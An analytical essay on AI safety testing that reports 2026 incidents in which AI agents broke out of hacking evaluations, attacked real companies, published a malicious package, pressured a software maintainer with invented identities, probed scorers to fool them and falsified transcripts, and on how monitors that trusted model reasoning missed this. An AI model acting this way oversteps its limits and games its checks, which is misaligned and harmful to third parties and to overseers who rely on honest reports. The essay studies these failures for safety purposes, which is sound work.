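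The agents' motives affect how testers should interpret their records. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

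Some agents tried to disguise their own actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Testers who treat a transcript as a faithful record of a run now have to make sure the model can't alter it.

### Anthropic's single layer of defence

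Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking ability since February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, and had added new benchmarks as models improved. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In August the company found a fourth, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

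All four took place in environments built by an outside partner, the security firm Irregular. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither company noticed until the review.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it continued after recognising that the system was real.
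- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after recognising a real company.
- The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times, but also broke into an outside system.

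In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had mostly relied on "a single layer of defense", a correctly configured test environment. It hadn't set explicit boundaries in the instructions, verified that the environment was sealed, or set up monitoring that could intervene during a run. It generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic already knew that stronger models required better security. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to harden its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort covered model weights, customer data and internal use of agents, but Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Using only fictional companies keeps a test low-risk only while the model stays inside it or can do little outside. Anthropic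 has since asked outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, among other new rules.

The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If failures occurred independently at that rate, a developer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But four of the six runs used the same scenario, so the risk was probably concentrated in a few badly configured challenges. The risk in those challenges may have been high, and a developer could not have detected it by running other challenges, no matter how many times.

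After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but the result depends on automated reviewers, and an earlier automated search had missed one of the four.

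### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had been misinformed about the internet, and their written reasoning often described real systems as part of a simulation. By the end of August, the company blamed both its security and the models' behaviour. In September, it concluded that the behaviour reflected two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

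Several experiments led to the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but had mostly failed to do so during the task.

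Anthropic also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, then had the model continue from there many times. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

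Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the company seemed real. The model took some action against the real company in about 69% of the unedited continuations. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice that access was forbidden cut it to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Clear instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm, even with the connection open.

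The new analysis also weakened one of the more hopeful observations from July. Anthropic had noted that the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it recognised that the target was real, but warned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. When Anthropic reran that model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result was probably luck.

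Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its automated monitoring also relied too much on the model's own account. A monitor designed mainly to catch sabotage flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't.

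### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits didn't lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models and described them in its system cards.

A decision in training Mythos 5 shows how a comparison with an earlier model can mislead. Anthropic trained one version with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked instead of working around the obstacle, and another without them because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and its scores were broadly comparable to those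 of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Employees also found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with a wider set of these exercises showed less biased reasoning than the released model. The original evaluations may have been quite accurate for what they covered, but they didn't include a long, impossible task with an open connection to the outside world. The two models' similar scores were therefore little help in predicting what they would do on such a task.

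### Cases at AISI, Meta and Google

In AISI's incident, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

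AISI most clearly describes how evaluators can keep relying on a judgement they made about older models. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier generations internet access, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

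Capability doesn't fully explain these results either. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, another very capable model, took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left, so these runs weren't fully independent.

Meta's case looks more like Anthropic's. Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular gave its model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Irregular was involved in both Meta's and Anthropic's incidents, so they are not independent evidence of an industry-wide failing. In September, Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express.

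### Did stronger models cause this?

One objection is that an open internet connection is dangerous whatever model is being tested. Anthropic's models didn't need to break out of the test environment, and they got into outside systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the four incidents involved Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are less capable than Mythos 5.

But neither model was weak by the standards of Anthropic's testing routine. The company had set up that routine a year earlier with Sonnet 3.7, and the final version of Opus 4.6 saturated all its hacking tests. The older models' involvement shows that the danger didn't begin with Mythos 5, but not that a model from early 2025 would have done the same.

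Anthropic built simulations to compare its models more systematically. One set gave an agent a coding task it couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Another gave it a hacking exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to cross the boundary in the coding tasks or did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

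| Model | Tried to cross the boundary | Did something severely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, never tried to cross a boundary, while Opus 4.6 tried in more than half its runs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models are simply more willing to cross boundaries. The harm figures are less encouraging. Anthropic emphasises the fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to about a third for the newest models, but that is still higher than the 21% for Opus 4.6.

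The exact rates are only rough evidence. They are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic doubts that the results rank its models precisely. The newest models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. Recognising the simulation seems to have made harmful actions more likely here, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

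Another experiment separates willingness from skill more clearly. Anthropic simulated the attack on Hugging Face with exploits made easy, so that a model needed little skill to carry it out. None of the eight models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that training can make a model willing to attack without making it more capable. Flawed environments may be hard to keep out of real training. Anthropic admits that some get past its checks, and that reviewers have sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about them.

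Newer models didn't always do better. Anthropic gave each model the research model's transcript up to the point where the research model began attacking neighbouring systems, then sampled one more step. Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did. That step followed a long record of another model's actions, so it is limited evidence of what Opus 5 would do from the start.

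### Which part of the harm depended on capability

Capability mattered most for getting out of OpenAI's environment, because the agents had to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. A model unable to do that would have stayed inside even if it had tried just as hard to leave. In the Anthropic and Meta incidents, a misconfiguration provided the way out, while AISI provided one on purpose.

The models' willingness to compromise infrastructure depended heavily on their training and instructions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, using the instructions and software from its products reduced the rate of such compromises more than a hundredfold, although the models' underlying ability was the same.

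In all these cases, greater capability probably increased the damage. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions to publish its package, after many failed attempts to set up the necessary account. A model that lost track of its task after an hour would probably have done little with the same open connection, and the misconfiguration might have gone unnoticed.

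So testers' reliance on one barrier, with little live monitoring behind it, is the part of these incidents that best fits the idea of a procedure calibrated on weak models. Configuration errors are ordinary, but they can lead to more harm when the model that gets out is more capable. Nobody has reported testing a model from early 2025 in a sealed copy of the same faulty environments, which would show how much of that potential harm is new. Anthropic's published simulations of the incidents go back only as far as Opus 4.6.

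## Do repeated passes turn safety work into a ritual?

AISI had accepted the risk of giving older models internet access, and it was slow to reconsider when stronger models arrived. Researchers have studied this kind of drift in other industries, mostly by working backwards from accidents. Their histories explain well how careful people can stop noticing a danger, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens, because people rarely write long inquiries into organisations that stayed alert.

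### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had come to accept damage to these rings, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

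The joint's designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers calculated how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded that the damage was within that limit and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. They recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and stopped discussing the original expectation that there would be none. Vaughan's main point was that nobody had to break a rule for this to happen. The engineers did their analyses, and NASA held a formal review before every flight.

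Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, attacked this logic. On one flight, a ring eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. But the rings weren't meant to erode at all, so Feynman took the erosion as a sign that something was wrong.

The damage was also more common on colder launches. The commission found damage on all four flights launched with joints at 63°F or colder, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damage, and the link to temperature is hard to see without the undamaged flights.

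So the shuttle's record was a series of warnings that hadn't yet led to disaster, not a series of passes. When a model passes every test, its testers have nothing abnormal to get used to. The concept fits AI testing better when something unexpected happens and people carry on, as OpenAI's staff did after the alert of 27 June.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI products in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Companies let a model's output trigger important actions, although an attacker can hide instructions in the material the model reads. Usually nothing bad happens, and over time the companies relax or drop human review. Rehberger argues that they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

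This is plausible, but less review isn't always a sign of drift. Models may have become better at resisting attacks, and a company that has measured this improvement has a good reason to drop a review. A month without problems is a much weaker reason. To show that habit is the cause, someone would have to find out which reason companies are acting on.

### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

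On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft that was supposed to find such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

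Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave blamed this assumption for turning the safety case into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the safety case as finished although 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence team accepted it, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to check it properly.

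The 30-year record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The fire resulted from a combination of the original hot duct, a later extension of the hot-air system, and permanent refuelling equipment that the RAF added in 1989, so the Nimrod had flown for much of those 30 years without all three in place. A record of safe AI models has the same weakness, except that the changes between models are larger and harder to list.

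The Nimrod case is closer to a record of repeated passes than the NASA case is. NASA engineers saw the damage and explained it. The Nimrod safety case team already believed the aircraft was safe, so they didn't look very hard for problems.

### What result would have changed the decision?

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance even when the assurance is unwarranted. They describe the features and causes of historical cases so that organisations can examine their current work. An organisation can apply the idea by asking what result would have changed its decision. If nobody can name one, the work may be making people more confident without being able to reveal a danger.

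An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even with a good test. Suppose a company will delay a release if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Its test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the company's suspicion before the test is p, then by Bayes' rule an alarm raises it to

0.9p / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)]

For a weak model, p might be 0.1%. An alarm then raises the suspicion to only 0.9%, so the company releases the model whatever the test shows. For a strong model with p = 2%, an alarm raises the suspicion to about 16%, and the company delays the release. An alarm changes the decision only when p is above about 0.6%.

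The test is the same in both cases. If the staff carry over their starting assumption of 0.1% from the weak models, they will run the test on the strong one, get an alarm and release the model anyway. They would need to rethink that assumption, and a more accurate test might not help much. But if the test can't produce an alarming result, however dangerous the model is, they need a different test.

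A test can be worth running even if it changes no decisions. It may help researchers track a trend or give outsiders something to examine. If a developer's models are safe, a long series of tests should leave its release decisions unchanged. Better evidence of whether testing has become a ritual comes from what the developer said in advance would change its decisions, and from what it did when the results were bad.

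The check also covers only the dangers on its list. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who reviewed biases in safety management, point out that models of how to manage safety direct people's attention towards some issues and away from others. A developer could have excellent tests for biology, hacking and automated research, with a clear consequence for each result, and still be unprepared for a different danger.

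### Searching for something that is rarely there

A bad result can change the decision only if someone notices it. Psychologists have found two effects of rarity that seem to conflict.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in images like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They also gave up searching much sooner when tools were rare.

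Some of those misses may have been hasty button presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect almost disappeared in their version of the task when people could correct the answer they had just given. But the effect also appears among experts doing their usual work. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms to a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This study is the most relevant to safety work because the readers were trained and knew the stakes.

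In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and this group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called purple. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to stay consistent, didn't remove it. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening and harmless proposals as unethical.

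Levari and Wolfe both worked on a 2021 study, led by Wanyi Lyu, that largely reconciled the two results. People became more reluctant to report a rare target when they learned after each answer whether it was right, but reported it more readily when they got no feedback.

People who review AI transcripts seldom find out whether they were right, so this evidence suggests they will become more suspicious as misbehaviour gets rarer. But a transcript can be very long, so finding one bad action in it is more like searching luggage than judging a dot. A reviewer could plausibly both overreact to a mildly odd remark and stop reading before the serious part. This inference comes from experiments with pictures. Developers also now have AI models do much of the reading. These models may not tire over a shift, but people still decide what the models look for and how much of their output to read.

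Bad runs in AI testing can also be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. Anthropic's first search for security incidents found six bad runs out of 141,006, a rate over 200 times lower than that of Wolfe's rarest targets. The search missed the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributes to its search method rather than to dulled attention. It wanted to disclose quickly and had a huge volume of transcripts, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and the agent missed a set from runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

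So the failed search is evidence of haste, but haste doesn't explain why nobody noticed the break-in during the previous six months, when there was no rush. Inattention is one plausible explanation, and the testers' belief that the environment was sealed is another.

### Evaluation reports that don't say what would count as danger

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (mid-2025), Stein-Perlman examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified saying that their models weren't too dangerous. The companies published many scores but mostly didn't explain why those scores implied safety or what would have changed their minds.

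OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of o3. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as close to saturation, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed it below the "High" threshold and didn't explain why. In hacking, OpenAI's deep research system solved 70% of the professional-level challenges, and OpenAI also didn't say what score would have indicated danger. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice biology tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. The model's hacking results were low enough to suggest that it was safe, but Google DeepMind hadn't said what results would have suggested that it wasn't.

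These reports fail the check as published, but a company can have a good criterion and leave it out of a public document. The failure alone is evidence of weak reporting. Calling the safety work a ritual is a stronger claim, because it means that no result would have mattered inside the company either.

Some of Stein-Perlman's examples suggest that the tests couldn't have revealed much. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta had reached the right conclusion from a test that gave almost no evidence for it. This is a fairly pure case of probative blindness, but it could easily happen to a team running the test for the first time.

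The best candidate for ritual is LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capability. According to Stein-Perlman, the report on the Claude 4 models didn't mention this and said only that the models were below the threshold. Continuing to report a test after deciding that a pass can't rule out dangerous capability looks a lot like ritual. But Anthropic didn't make clear which tests its conclusion depended on, so this one may have had no influence.

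Stein-Perlman didn't expect evaluation results to affect the companies' safeguards or release decisions much. That was too pessimistic, at least for biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI both added precautionary safeguards that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has strong and commercially costly biological safeguards because of concerning results in its trials. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the safeguards exist and block some requests from paying customers.

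### Frameworks without probabilities

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism of the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose members generally expect superhuman AI to end in disaster, but the paper represents only the three writers' views.

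None of the five frameworks included a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Collman and colleagues think a framework should at least address the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it can't provide adequate protection, and the risk that remains after all protections. They found that the frameworks neglected false negatives and often treated a measured capability as the actual one, although a test shows only the least a model can do.

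Collman and colleagues also point to a gap in Anthropic's policy. It required a compelling case that the threats the company wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk, but Anthropic also said there that persuasion by AI wasn't understood well enough to include in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a risk is a poor reason to treat it as small.

The criticism of false negatives is strong, because a developer that doesn't know how often its tests miss a danger can't work out how much a pass should reassure anyone. The demand for probabilities is less convincing as a protection against ritual, because a number can be part of a ritual too. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes numerical estimates of catastrophic failure. But according to Feynman, before Challenger NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000,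 while its working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Numerical estimates do at least let people see how much they disagree, in this case by a factor of a thousand.

Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. A bad result on the check is less likely to change a decision when the company hasn't prepared to pause. These frameworks are now out of date, and Anthropic has since replaced the whole structure of its policy, so the criticism doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

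If every new model crossed a threshold and nothing happened, that would be a much clearer sign of ritual. The nearest case is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company said in November it had met. If its mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR finds plausible, the announcement came nearly four months late. That is a serious delay for an early warning, but Anthropic did announce the crossing, so the threshold hadn't become a formality.

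### What outside reviewers found

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models is low while doubting that Anthropic had shown it.

The pattern was clear in METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a staff survey. METR found significant problems with the survey, including a small sample, answer options that were too coarse, and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's earlier research had already shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

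METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

When a conclusion stays the same after its support has collapsed, people may have reached it first and collected the evidence afterwards, or they may have had good informal reasons for it and written them up badly. The miscounted answer looks like carelessness. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after METR's review, so the criticism had some effect, even if it didn't change the verdict.

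In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

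This is the strongest evidence of probative blindness from the AI field so far. If the methods might have produced the same "low" risk rating for a riskier model, that rating should reassure people much less than 186 pages of analysis might suggest. The reviewers also based their agreement largely on what the models couldn't do, so it will count for less as models get stronger.

It still isn't evidence that repetition caused the blindness. This was only Anthropic's second report of this kind, and the science is young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, adds that companies' claims about this risk are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Claims can be impossible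 to disprove from the first report onward, and such claims will pass every review.

The verdicts have changed slightly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months in its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests.

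Those eleven months are harder to excuse than a badly worded survey. Throughout, people relied on a safeguard that wasn't working as they thought, and routine checks didn't reveal the problem. Staff may have trusted the filter because nothing had gone wrong, as with the Nimrod. Or the cause may have been an obscure technical fault that an alert team would also have missed. To tell which, we would need to know who was supposed to check the filter and whether they had stopped.

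### Practising on harmless models

Some of this work was explicitly practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk from misaligned behaviour in models Anthropic had already released. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and published the report "as practice" for obligations that might come later. An internal team and METR each reviewed it.

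The pilot was useful in the way a fire drill is, even though it seemed unlikely to change any decision, since few people expected models already in wide use to turn out to be dangerous saboteurs. Writing the report forced staff to spell out an argument they had never had to make before, and it let outside reviewers attack that argument when mistakes would do little harm. A developer that waited for a dangerous model would have to learn all this in a hurry, probably with a release date approaching.

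Some evidence suggests the practice was useful. Within four months, Anthropic had promised similar reports for its stronger new models. METR also reviewed the one for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. It is useful to learn this from a model that probably can't do much damage. Conditions for reviewers have also improved. METR had only Anthropic's internal report for the October review, but for the November one it received extensive other non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact.

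So it would be a mistake to drop these procedures for models that are almost certainly harmless. Using them on such models is a rehearsal, which should be judged by whether people learned something and changed the procedure afterwards. The risk reports have done reasonably well by that standard.

Rehearsals on harmless models have two weaknesses, though. First, a procedure that can't detect danger gives the same correct answer, "safe", as one that can, so staff can become quick and confident without finding out which kind they have. Second, staff practise only what to do after a pass. Writing a careful argument for release is a different skill from telling executives that a finished, profitable model can't be released, and no one has yet had to do the latter for these reports.

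Before Challenger's final launch, NASA had completed its formal reviews for all 24 earlier shuttle flights. With that practice, engineers at NASA and Thiokol had become very good at documenting why the latest O-ring damage was acceptable. When Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay, they had no comparable experience of arguing against a flight.

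## Do false alarms about weak models make later warnings easier to dismiss?

Repeated warnings that come to nothing may lead people to dismiss a later warning about a real danger, just as repeated passes on safety tests may lead them to stop looking for danger. In late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were already discounting AI safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

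People call false alarms "crying wolf", but they use the phrase for three different things. One is knowingly making a false claim, as the boy in the fable does when he shouts that there is a wolf. A company that exaggerated a model's abilities to impress investors would be doing much the same, and would deserve to lose credibility.

People also use "false alarm" for a precaution that proves unnecessary. Someone who correctly warns of a small chance of serious harm and guards against it should expect the precaution to prove unnecessary most of the time. It is also hard to tell an unnecessary precaution from a successful one. Programmers spent years fixing the date problems they expected in the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the programmers had exaggerated.

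Finally, monitoring software can raise too many flags. A flag only means that someone should look, so a false one doesn't imply that anybody was dishonest or had poor judgement. But the people who have to check may still get tired of it.

Warnings of small risks should reduce trust only slowly when the dangers don't appear. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated dangers. Even if all ten estimates are right, there is a 35% chance that none of the dangers appears (0.9¹⁰), so that outcome is only weak evidence that the person overstates risks. After 30 such warnings, the chance that none of the dangers appears is about 4%, and it becomes reasonable to think that the person overstates risks. If each warning gave a chance of only 1%, it would take about 300 warnings to reach a similar point. Warnings can be judged this way only if they include a clear prediction and a date,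 and many warnings about AI have neither.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Suppose that answering an alarm costs C, that a danger nobody answers costs L, and that the danger is real with probability p. If answering the alarm prevents the whole loss, the alarm is worth raising when

p × L > C

The AI researcher Katja Grace applies this reasoning to the fable. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth tolerating up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf.

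This rule leaves out what a false alarm does to the next one. Let d be the drop in the chance that people answer the next real alarm. If one more real attack is coming, and people would otherwise be certain to respond, a false alarm adds d × L to the expected loss. The alarm is then worth raising when

p × L > C + (1 − p) × d × L

If L is still a hundred times C and each false alarm makes people half a percentage point less likely to respond next time, p has to be above 1.5%, which allows about 66 false alarms per wolf instead of 99. If the drop is five percentage points, p has to be above 5.7%, which allows about 16. So even a fairly small loss of trust can eliminate most of Grace's allowance.

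The person raising the alarm and the people answering it may also have different stakes. A shepherd might lose everything to a wolf, while the neighbours lose a night's sleep with each alarm and have much less to gain by coming. If a wolf is only ten times as bad for them as getting out of bed, they should stop coming once fewer than one alarm in ten is real, although the shepherd still has good reason to shout. The same could easily happen between a safety team that wants to delay a release and the sales staff whom the delay would hurt.

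### Why most flags for a rare event are false

Even a very good monitor produces mostly false flags when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts of a model's work. It flags 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares a weak model, which does something dangerous in one transcript out of 10,000, with a strong model that does so in one out of 100. (These numbers are invented.)

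| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous transcripts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous transcripts flagged | 99 | 9,900 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1% | 50% |

A reviewer who dismissed every flag on the weak model without reading it would be right 99% of the time. If the reviewer did the same with the strong model, half the dismissals would be wrong. The number of flags would be a poor sign of this change, because it only roughly doubles, from 10,098 to 19,800, while the number of dangerous transcripts rises a hundredfold.

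A second check greatly reduces false alarms. If another monitor with the same accuracy examines only the flagged transcripts from the weak model, about 98 dangerous and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so about half the remaining flags are correct. But this works only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two AI reviewers built on the same model may well misjudge the same misleading transcript.

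### Tornado warnings

Some of the best field data on how much false alarms reduce people's trust in warnings come from American tornado warnings. About three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers. Researchers call this share the false-alarm ratio.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. They adjusted for other factors, such as the strength of each tornado and how much warning people had. They estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between areas) came with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

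Those are large effects. False alarms and warning times mattered about equally, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by changing how readily it issues warnings. But they counted casualties and didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. The estimate implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of a protective response.

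But these people didn't seem to know how often their warnings were false. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict its residents' impressions at all. Perhaps frequent false alarms change habits without changing opinions, or perhaps the link between false alarms and behaviour has some other cause. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

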